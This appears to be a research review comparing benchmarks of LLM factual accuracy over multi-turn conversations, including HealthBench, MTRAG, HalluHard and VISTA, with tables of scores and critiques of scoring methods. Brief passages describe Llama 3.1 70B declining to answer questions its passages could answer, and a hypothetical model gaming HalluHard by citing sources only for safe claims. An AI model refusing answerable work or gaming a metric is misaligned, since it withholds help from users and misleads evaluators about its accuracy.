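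The variation between runs still matters to users, and setting the model's sampling temperature to zero didn't eliminate it. With the full instruction, this change cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In split conversations, unreliability stayed at around 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. KnowMT-Bench has one answer per question in each setting, so it can't measure this variation.

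Laban and colleagues give four likely causes: models answer too early and fill in missing details with assumptions, rely too much on their earlier attempts, give too little attention to the middle turns, and write overlong replies. The last answers also get longer than necessary as models build on earlier attempts, which resembles the extra statements in KnowMT-Bench.

### When the final message repeats everything

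The recap condition is most like KnowMT-Bench, because its final message contains all the information and makes sense on its own. Comparing it with the concatenated condition shows how the history affects answers to a standalone last question. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Split | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
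| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Repeating the instruction at the end recovered about half of the loss, but GPT-4o still scored 14.3 points lower than when it got the same list without a conversation. In KnowMT-Bench, GPT-4o's factual F1 fell by only 0.9 points. The two scales aren't comparable, and the histories also differ a lot. In the recap condition, the history often contains GPT-4o's own failed attempts at the question it has to answer, while the earlier turns in KnowMT-Bench ask other questions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, planted mistakes did the most harm when they were related to the last question.

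As a remedy, Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. This repeats the information and also removes the failed attempts.

### Do separable turns make models look better?

Laban and colleagues call a conversation "episodic" if each turn contains a task that graders can evaluate separately. They argue that episodic tests overestimate how well models perform in conversation. KnowMT-Bench is episodic in this sense.

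Their direct evidence is a seventh task, translating a ten-sentence document from German. In the split version, the user supplied two more sentences per turn, and the model could translate them without changing its earlier work. GPT-4o's BLEU score was 40.9 in this version and 35.9 with the whole document at once, while GPT-4o-mini scored about the same in both. This fits their argument, but it is one task with two models. BLEU also measures overlap in wording and could miss errors that affect the whole document.

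Whether an episodic test overestimates performance depends on what its users want to know. KnowMT-Bench would overestimate how well models handle a driver who reveals their situation gradually. For someone who asks a series of complete questions, its smaller drops are more relevant than the 39% drop.

### Factual questions and newer models

Handa and Azad, whose simulated user reveals factual questions clue by clue, used the same conditions. Their clues don't give away the intermediate answers. For example, one says that a show was created by whoever voices Glenn Quagmire, so the model still has to work out who that is.

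Their ten models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6-27B, both newer than any model in the original study. The 17% loss without retrieval is less than half of what Laban and colleagues found. The largest model in each family kept 94.3% of its full score with the concatenated version, so rewording again explained only a small part of the loss.

Unreliability rose by 47% in Handa and Azad's study, compared with 112% in the original. The smaller increase doesn't show that newer models handle multi-turn conversations better, because the tasks changed too. Handa and Azad scored short answers and counted the best attempt in each conversation. The loss could be larger or smaller for a paragraph that has to include several facts.

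There are clearer signs of progress on coding. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* reports that GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept 85% accuracy, which none of the 15 models in the original study reached with split instructions.

Training can also reduce the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in split conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%, partly by teaching it to wait for missing information. The test sets had only about 100 instructions per task, but the gain is too large to be noise. The researchers conclude that the problem of missing information is largely solvable. For factual questions, the training would need examples that teach the model when it has enough information to answer, since a user may never supply the remaining details.

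### Questions about documents

For MTRAG, Katsis and colleagues had annotators write dependent questions while talking to a live retrieval system. After each question, the annotators corrected the set of retrieved passages and edited the system's answer before asking the next one. They edited more than nine in ten answers. The edited answers are both the gold answers and the history for later questions, so each gold answer fits the conversation before it.

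One user asks where the comic-book character Doctor Strange gets his powers, then what he was before he had them, then "how many films does he appear in". The retrieved passages don't give a total, so the gold answer states this and lists some films. Human editing made the answer suit the conversation, but its list of films includes a comic, *The Amazing Spider-Man*, which the passage describes as a series Doctor Strange appeared in under the writer J. Michael Straczynski.

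GPT-4o's answer to the same question adds *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, a real film that the passages don't mention. In MTRAG, models are supposed to base their answers on the passages, so a fact from memory can count against them, much as a true statement missing from the gold answer does in KnowMT-Bench.

If the passages contain no answer at all, the model should say it doesn't know. Katsis and colleagues use a separate judge to detect such replies, with over 97% accuracy, and then apply these rules:

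| | The model gives at least a partial answer | The model says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The passages contain at least a partial answer | Normal score | 0 |
| The passages contain no answer | 0 | 1 |

Without these rules, the scores would be badly misleading. On the 55 unanswerable questions, an ordinary comparison with the gold answers gave GPT-4o 0.66 out of 1. With the rules it got 0.20, which means it declined to answer only 11 of the 55. Qwen 2.5 72B got 0.07. Llama 3.1 70B did better, at 0.44, partly because it declined to answer too often, including when the passages contained the answer. KnowMT-Bench has no unanswerable questions, so it can't reward a model for recognizing one.

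### First turns and later turns

Finding the right passages was much harder after the first turn. The best search method placed 89% of the relevant passages in its top five results for first questions and 47% for later ones, even when a model rewrote each question to stand alone.

Dependence on earlier turns explains little of this drop. Among later questions, the figure was 48% for those that stood alone and 42% for those that depended on earlier turns. The later questions probably needed passages that were harder to find. Annotators started from prepared questions, some from existing datasets, and then had to vary the questions so that the relevant passages changed.

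The drop in answer quality depends on the measure. When GPT-4o received the correct passages, its score for keeping to them fell from 0.86 on first turns to 0.74 on later ones, but its score from judges comparing its answers with the gold answers fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Neither drop isolates the effect of the conversation, because the later turns ask different questions. Katsis and colleagues have rewritten versions of the later questions but use them only for search. Giving a model the rewritten question and the same passages, without the earlier turns, would provide a baseline for measuring the conversation's effect.

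*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) scores one turn from each of 666 new conversations. Of the questions used to test search, 45.7% depend on earlier turns, compared with 17.7% of the later questions in MTRAG. Rewriting these dependent questions raised the share of relevant passages in the top five from 39% to 52%.

They also added questions that remain unclear even with the whole conversation, such as one about an unnamed fast-food chain. A good reply asks the user what they mean, or lists the possible answers if there are only a few. Models did consistently poorly on these questions, even though they were instructed to ask for more information when necessary. They tended to choose one plausible meaning and answer that. Some newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, were better than the models in the first study at saying that the passages didn't contain the answer.

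### A rubric for one conversation

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores the next reply in each conversation against a rubric, a list of criteria written by doctors, instead of a single gold answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the project involved 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation and that models generated most of the conversations.

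Each criterion carries positive or negative points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a criterion can concern factual accuracy, but also whether the reply directs the patient to more urgent care when necessary or whether it follows the user's instructions.

| | Must-have facts in KnowMT-Bench | HealthBench rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One question, with or without a history | The next reply in one conversation |
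| Covers | Facts from the gold answer | Facts, safety advice and other behaviour |
| Importance | Every fact counts equally | Doctors assign points |
| Extra true statements | Lower factual precision | Matter only if a criterion covers them |

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, 6 for naming the warning signs of a heart attack, and −8 for suggesting rest first. A reply that does all three gets 8 of the 16 available points, the same as a mediocre but harmless reply might get. *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring "compensatory", since good content can make up for bad. It instead requires a reply to cover enough of the criteria to pass a threshold. KnowMT-Bench would count the suggestion to rest towards a separate hallucination score if the gold answer contradicted it.

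The doctors who wrote HealthBench's rubrics saw the whole conversation, so they could leave out advice the patient had already received and add criteria for details the patient had mentioned. But a rubric that relies on those details can't be used to test the last question alone, so HealthBench can't measure how much the earlier turns changed the answer.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that the doctors chose the criteria and their weights without a stated reason or a formal link to medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This would make the sources of the criteria easier to check, but a guideline can't show which of its recommendations matters most to a patient in a particular conversation.

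The model GPT-4.1 applies the rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with doctors' about as often as doctors' verdicts agreed with each other. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, so this isn't a very demanding standard.

### HealthBench scores

OpenAI has published scores for several of its models on the full benchmark, a harder subset, and a version limited to criteria that at least two doctors had validated. The table shows the scores for three of the models, in percent.

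| Model | Full benchmark | Hard | Validated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4o is 35 points behind GPT-5 on the full benchmark but only 7 points behind on the validated criteria. The validated criteria may be easier to meet. Much of the gap on the full benchmark may also come from criteria on which doctors would disagree.

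The Decoder reports that, by April 2025, replies from o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than replies written by doctors. The models' replies met more of the criteria, but this doesn't show that the models would treat patients better, because a busy doctor might reasonably give a shorter reply that omits several criteria.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians and has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) again describes the task as writing the next reply, which graders check against a rubric for that case. But most cases barely test conversation, because only 115 (22%) have a second user turn that refines the question, according to *MDIA* (2026).

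*MDIA* also found that the public reference code for running the test passes only the last user message to the model. In those 115 cases, the model would have to answer without the earlier information the question depends on, and would then lose points under the rubric for missing it. Anyone comparing scores needs to know whether the developers sent the whole conversation.

Recent scores are close together. In September 2026, the software company Vellum listed GPT-6 Astra at 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 56.6%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because they include an adjustment for reply length and come from a different set of cases.

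### Long Chinese dialogues

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has much longer conversations, of 12 to 76 turns. Its 209 tasks are in Chinese, and each is built around one of six ways in which chatbots had failed real users. Only some of these types of failure are relevant to factual answers.

| Dimension | What the last reply has to do | Relevance to factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | Apply a detail the user mentioned much earlier | Direct, because it also requires outside facts |
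| Precise execution | Obey dozens of rules about format and numbers | Little |
| Constraint synthesis | Use the latest version of each revised value | Indirect, because an old value makes the answer wrong |
| Object localization | Pick out the items that meet several conditions | Little |
| Action suppression | Hold back until formal conditions are met | Little |
| Reference resolution | Work out what a word such as "it" refers to | Indirect, because the model has to understand the question first |

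In one constraint-memory task, the user mentions cat hair on the couch in the second turn. More than 40 turns later, they ask for ten flowers for their home and suggest lilies, which are poisonous to cats. Ye and colleagues took the correct answers for this dimension from legal, medical and toxicological sources. For the other five dimensions, the dialogue alone is enough to determine the answer.

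A reply that recommends a flower poisonous to cats gets zero, however good the rest is. This is harsher than factual F1, which one dangerous statement among 20 good ones would barely change, and it better reflects what a cat owner needs.

GPT-5.5 did best on constraint memory, meeting 71.2% of the weighted criteria, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.0%. Grok 4.5 met only 48.9%, despite coming second overall. In the cat task, its answer accounted for the cat and treated lilies as dangerous but recommended other poisonous flowers, so the failure was in applying a fact rather than recalling the conversation. Asking each model for ten flowers for a home with a cat, with no earlier turns, would separate the two kinds of failure, but Ye and colleagues don't report such a test.

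The last questions in reference resolution tasks are the purest examples of dependence on earlier turns. In one task, the user sets a strict review procedure for refund requests that come with evidence, and much later discusses another kind of request that follows an ordinary procedure. The user finally asks whether "it" still goes that way. The expected answer is about the refund requests, although Ye and colleagues acknowledge that, judging from the nearby turns alone, "it" most resembles the newer kind. Asking the user what they mean might be the better reply, as it would be for the unclear questions in MTRAG-UN. Scores on reference resolution ranged from 20.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 78.0% for Grok 4.5.

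Across all six dimensions, GPT-5.5 met 77.2% of the weighted criteria but met every criterion in only 41.1% of its replies. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, and a task can have up to 176 criteria, so the 41.1% figure doesn't mean that the model fails most long conversations.

Reasoning before answering raised the overall score by 7 to 14 points in the five model families where users can turn it on or off. Laban and colleagues found earlier that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much in split conversations as models without reasoning did. These results are compatible because a model can score higher with reasoning and still lose a similar share of its score in conversation.

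Ye and colleagues also tested how earlier replies affect the last one. They gave 17 models the same user messages with three kinds of history: the model's own replies, replies by GPT-5.5, or no replies.

| Dimension | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | 44.3% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Constraint synthesis | 61.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Action suppression | 56.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

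On constraint synthesis, removing the model's own replies helped as much as replacing them with better ones. Those replies often repeated prices or dates that the user later changed, and the old values interfered with the new ones. On constraint memory, GPT-5.5's replies helped because they turned a passing remark about a cat into an explicit requirement for pet-safe plants. With those replies in the history, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 13.8% to 54.3%. A fixed history written by a strong model can therefore state requirements that the tested model would otherwise have to infer, and a high score with such a history doesn't show that the tested model would have done so.

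## Checking long answers without a gold answer

In KnowMT-Bench, a statement that the gold answer doesn't cover lowers factual precision whether it is true or false. Other tests split a reply into claims and check each one against an encyclopedia, search results or the source that the reply cites, instead of a gold answer. True additions then don't lower the score, and the checker can catch a false statement on a point that no annotator anticipated.

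The drawback is that these tests have no list of what the reply should contain. The table shows three invented replies to the question about taxing a vehicle in Northern Ireland. The third reply's false details are about matters the gold answer doesn't cover.

| Reply | Factual recall | Factual precision | False claims found by looking them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the insurance certificate only | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
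| Names all four documents and adds six true details | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Names all four documents and adds six details, two of them false | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Looking up the claims distinguishes the second reply from the third, which the gold answer can't do. But it also gives a perfect score to the first reply, which leaves out three of the four facts.

### FActScore and LongFact

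FActScore (Min et al., 2023) made this method popular. It splits a model-written biography into atomic statements and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. LongFact (Wei et al., 2024) covers a wider range of subjects, and its checker, SAFE, uses web search results instead of Wikipedia.

Wei and colleagues also found a partial substitute for a list of required facts. If a reply has *S* supported statements and a reader would want about *K* of them, then

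recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1).

With *K* = 10, the first invented reply gets 0.1 and the second gets 1. But a reply with ten true statements about the history of vehicle tax would also get 1, because the formula counts facts whether or not the reader needs them.

LongFact has since become too easy. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models, and all of them have rates below 10% on both LongFact's questions about concepts and its questions about objects. The rates for gpt-5-thinking are 1.1% on concepts and 1.4% on objects. With web search, they are 0.7% and 0.8%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. If a model already gets 99 claims in 100 right, a better one can barely score higher, and the checker's mistakes can matter more than the difference between the two models.

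FActScore gave a wider range of rates without browsing, from 3.7% to 37.7%. With browsing, all five models in the second chart were between 1.0% and 5.7%.

### How HalluHard checks a claim

HalluHard, released in February 2026, is much harder. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A simulated user asks two follow-ups, and Fan and colleagues score all three replies. Since nobody has to write a gold answer, the follow-ups can depend on what the model has just said. In a sample conversation about testing for hallucinations, the model recommends a benchmark, and the user calls it "rather simplistic" and asks about open-ended generation.

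Outside coding, an instruction attached to every question tells the model to cite a source wherever it relies on one. The checker then works in four steps:

1. An extractor finds the claims that come with a citation.
2. The checker picks five of them at random from each reply, or takes them all if there are fewer.
3. It searches the web for the cited source and opens the full text, including PDFs.
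4. A judge model decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. The legal version of the judge's instructions requires every detail in the citation to match the real record, including the year, the court and any page number. It also requires the source to support the whole claim. If the judge can't open the source for technical reasons, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination.

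One claim in the sample conversation fails only the second part. The claim is that SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the paper that introduced it. The paper is real and the citation is correct, but according to the paper, the reference answers should not change over time.

These rules make HalluHard's hallucination rates much higher than those in KnowMT-Bench, where a statement counts as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the gold answer. HalluHard also counts a true claim with the wrong source. However, it doesn't count a false statement with no citation, because the extractor skips it. A model that ignored the instruction and cited sources only for its safest claims could therefore get a lower rate without being more accurate.

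Coding replies need a different check, because a search for a function that the model defined earlier in its own code would find nothing. A judge with web search instead reads the whole reply and looks for packages that don't exist, wrong installation steps and misused functions. One such error makes the whole reply count as a hallucination.

### Agreement with human annotators

To test the extractor and the judge, Fan and colleagues had two people go through ten replies to research questions. Both people found the same 120 claims, and the extractor found all of these plus eight more. On inspection, seven of the eight were valid claims that one or both people had missed.

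The judge agreed with the human annotators on about 88% of the 120 shared claims. If the claims were independent, sampling error alone would make this figure uncertain by about six points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same reply tend to share a subject and may share sources.

The second check was on law, where one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 94% of the verdicts on whether the source was real and 86% of those on whether it supported the claim. Reviewing a verdict instead of reaching one independently may encourage agreement. Neither check covered medical guidelines or code.

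When the judge was wrong about sources, it was usually too strict. For example, it rejected a real physics article because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. A reader could still find that article easily, so the wrong page number does far less harm than an invented paper, but both count as source failures.

It wrongly accepted some claims as supported and wrongly rejected others. It accepted a claim that a trademark ruling set out a general rule on puns, although the human reviewer found that the ruling was narrower. It also rejected a summary of a book on learning because the book didn't contain the summary's sample questions for physics students. The two people also disagreed about how closely a claim has to follow the wording of its source.

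The new judge improves on SAFE mainly because it has access to full texts. In half of the cases where the new judge was right about whether a claim was supported and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little evidence. For one claim about particle physics, SAFE found only search snippets describing a general review and marked the claim unsupported, while the new judge found the relevant discussion in the review itself.

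### Results with and without web search

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and all 200 in coding. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, averaged over the three replies.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
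| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |

The averages mix shares of replies, used for coding, with shares of claims, used for everything else. Excluding coding, search lowers Claude Opus 4.5's average from 71.5% to 30.6% and GPT-5.2's from 60.9% to 45.7%. Search therefore improves Opus's results on cited claims by more than it improves its overall average. But with search, Opus did slightly worse in coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law.

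GPT-5 with reasoning got about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, but its average hallucination rate on HalluHard without search is 64.8%. HalluHard asks harder questions and also fails true claims with bad citations, so the higher rate doesn't mean that most of what the model writes is false. But someone who relied on those citations in a legal or medical document would often run into trouble.

Larger models had lower error rates, with GPT-5-nano at 85.1% and the full-size GPT-5 at 71.8%. The effect of reasoning was less consistent. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% as reasoning effort rose from low to high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort levels, and DeepSeek's reasoning version was no better on average than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more also write longer replies with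 more claims and sources, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

The newest model in these results came out in December 2025, and developers have since released several stronger ones. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the same model with and without search than for judging current systems.

### Bad citations and unsupported claims

Web search fixes citations more reliably than it fixes the claims attached to them. The next table splits hallucinated claims on research questions into those whose source is missing or wrongly cited and those that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The figures are percentages of all claims checked, and the last column is the first minus the second.

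| Model | All hallucinated claims | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source real, but claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3 | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 22.6 |

With search, both models cited a missing or wrong source for only 6% to 7% of claims. GPT-5.2 still made nearly as many claims that its real sources didn't support as it did without search. But because many more of its claims now had real sources, the unsupported share of those claims fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

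One reason for the remaining errors is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly in that format. The judge could open them, so it had evidence that the models lacked. This suggests that better tools would lower the error rate, though a model still shouldn't describe a paper it hasn't read.

Opus cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which found more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why Opus's sources supported its claims more often. If so, part of Opus's lead comes from citing pages that are easier to read. Those pages may suit someone who wants a quick explanation, but a researcher who needs the original study might prefer the papers.

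### Why errors increase over three replies

Fan and colleagues blame the rising error rates in law, research and medicine on models building on their own mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many false references from seven models' first replies to research questions reappeared later. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | False references in first replies | Repeated later | Share repeated |
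|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across all seven models, 137 of 1,860 false references (7.4%) came back. GPT-5.2 was the exception at 20%, partly because it had fewer false references to begin with.

Repetition on this scale can't add much to the error rate. The checker checks at most 1,000 later claims per model (100 conversations, two later replies in each, and up to five claims per reply). If each repeated reference made one of these claims a hallucination, repetition would account for about 3.4 points of GPT-5.2's later hallucination rate and 1 point of Opus's.

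Even these figures probably overstate the increase, because a repeated reference takes the place of another claim that might also have failed. On research questions, 79% of GPT-5.2's claims and 84% of Opus's fail anyway. If the displaced claims would have failed at the same rates, the net increase would be about 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.2 for Opus.

This is a rough calculation. One bad reference can support several claims, and an early mistake can lead to new ones that don't repeat it. The simulated user sees the model's replies, so it might ask for more detail about a paper that the model invented. The model would then have to correct the mistake or invent more details. Counting repeated references misses these new claims.

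The other likely cause is that the simulated user's questions become more specific. A separate experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that models do worst on specific questions about little-known things. They asked 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar.

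Models tended to decline questions about made-up items but to give false answers about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but too little to make it correct. Errors would therefore rise as a conversation moved from a broad legal principle to a minor case, even if every earlier reply had been perfect.

The scoring may partly explain the fall in coding. Suppose a model misuses 2% of the functions it calls. A reply with 20 calls then has a 33% chance of at least one error, while a reply with 5 calls has a 10% chance. If later requests call for less code, the share of replies with an error drops sharply even though the model still misuses 2% of the functions it calls.

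Researchers could separate the effect of the history from that of the questions by rewriting the third question in each dialogue so that it stands alone, then asking it with and without the conversation. They could keep the same checker, since it doesn't need a gold answer.

### Carrying facts from turn to turn

HalluHard checks each claim against its own source, so it can miss a conflict between two replies. If the first reply states that a rule applies throughout the UK and the third that it applies only in England, the judge checks the two claims separately. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checker that keeps a record of the conversation. The checker uses supplied documents instead of web search, so it tests whether a reply is faithful to those documents.

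VISTA extracts the claims in each reply, using the earlier turns to work out what words such as "it" refer to. It also extracts claims that a sentence takes for granted, such as "embroidery is a needlework technique" in "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique." VISTA then checks each claim against the document supplied for that turn and against a store of claims from earlier turns.

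If neither supports the claim, VISTA labels it as contradicted, lacking evidence, subjective, or an admission of not knowing. These labels are more informative than a single "neutral" verdict, which would cover both opinions and unsupported factual claims. VISTA then adds verified and subjective claims to the store for later turns.

In one conversation, the speaker calls Michael Jackson the king of pop and compares him with Elvis Presley, the king of rock and roll. The document for that turn is about only Jackson, but VISTA can still verify the statement about Elvis because a claim from an earlier turn covers it.

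The store can also preserve mistakes. If VISTA wrongly verifies a claim in the first reply, that claim becomes evidence for checking the third reply. Subjective claims carry a similar risk. VISTA's instructions use "Most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern" as an example of a subjective claim, although a survey could test it. Once that claim is in the store, a later reply could repeat it and VISTA might mark it as verified.

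### Tests of VISTA

Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA as a detector by measuring how often it agreed with existing human labels of replies as supported or unsupported. They compared it with a version of FActScore and a single judge model that read the whole reply. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, with all three using DeepSeek-V3.

| Dataset | Labelled replies | VISTA | FActScore | Single judge |
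|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 500, last turns only | 59.6 | 58.8 | 53.2 |
| BEGIN | 500, last turns only | 84.6 | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| FaithDial | 2,229 | 81.7 | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| FADE | 639 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |

VISTA did best on all four datasets, though it beat FActScore by less than a point on AIS. The results were similar with seven other models, except that with Llama-3.1-70B the single judge scored slightly higher than VISTA on BEGIN and FaithDial.

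The original labels partly explain the low scores. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 of the replies claim by claim and disagreed with the original label for 26.4% of them, usually because they found something unsupported in a reply that the dataset had passed. VISTA, with either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5, matched the students' labels for 92.5% of replies, but always choosing the more common label would have matched 83.3%. DeepSeek-V3 also drafted the claims that the students edited, which may have raised its score.

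Carrying claims forward made almost no difference to accuracy on FaithDial (81.70% with the store, 81.74% without it), where few replies depend on facts from earlier turns. Hiding the earlier turns from the claim extractor lowered accuracy to 77.2%. KnowMT-Bench's splitter works without those turns, so this is indirect evidence that giving it the dialogue would improve its scores, although the benchmark's last questions are easier to understand alone.

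The store was more useful for finding contradictions. Lewis and colleagues tested each method on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier one. The F1 scores below combine the share of contradictions each method found with the share of its reports that were correct.

| Checking model | VISTA | VISTA with the full dialogue | Full dialogue, no stored claims | Single judge |
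|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

The standard version did badly because it compares claims without the conversation around them. "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "the assistant's brother lives in the city" could both be true if there are two brothers, and only the dialogue shows there is just one. Giving the checking model the full dialogue fixed much of this. Adding the stored claims then helped DeepSeek-V3 and Llama a great deal but made almost no difference to GPT-5, which could find the earlier statements without them.

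As a single judge, Llama scores 67.0, barely above the 66.7 it would get by calling every dialogue contradictory. GPT-5 scores 89.1, well above that baseline and higher than the more elaborate method. A strong enough model may only need to read the whole conversation to find contradictions, though checking claims separately still makes it easier to see what went wrong.

A test of the last answer can't find these contradictions at all, even when they leave the user unsure which reply to believe.

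### Checking claims and omissions together

HalluHard doesn't measure completeness. A reply with five safe claims and nothing useful would get a perfect score, and so would a reply about taxing a car that never mentioned the MOT certificate. Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per reply keeps the comparison fair, because a model can't improve its score simply by writing less. The fixed number also stops long replies from dominating the results.

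FactRBench reports both the share of a reply's statements that web sources support and the share of reference facts that the reply covers. Adding a similar web check to KnowMT-Bench would help settle the main uncertainty about its results, which is whether the neutral statements are true. The gold answers can't show this, and neutral statements make up more of the answer in dialogue, on average.

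Researchers could still use the must-have facts to measure omissions and look up only the neutral statements on the web. Checking five neutral statements per answer would take about 8,000 checks per model, with each of the 801 questions asked once alone and once at the end of a dialogue. If the neutral statements were true equally often in both settings, the drop in precision would mostly reflect longer answers. If more of them were false in dialogue, the conversation would also be making the model less accurate, which the hallucination score would not detect.
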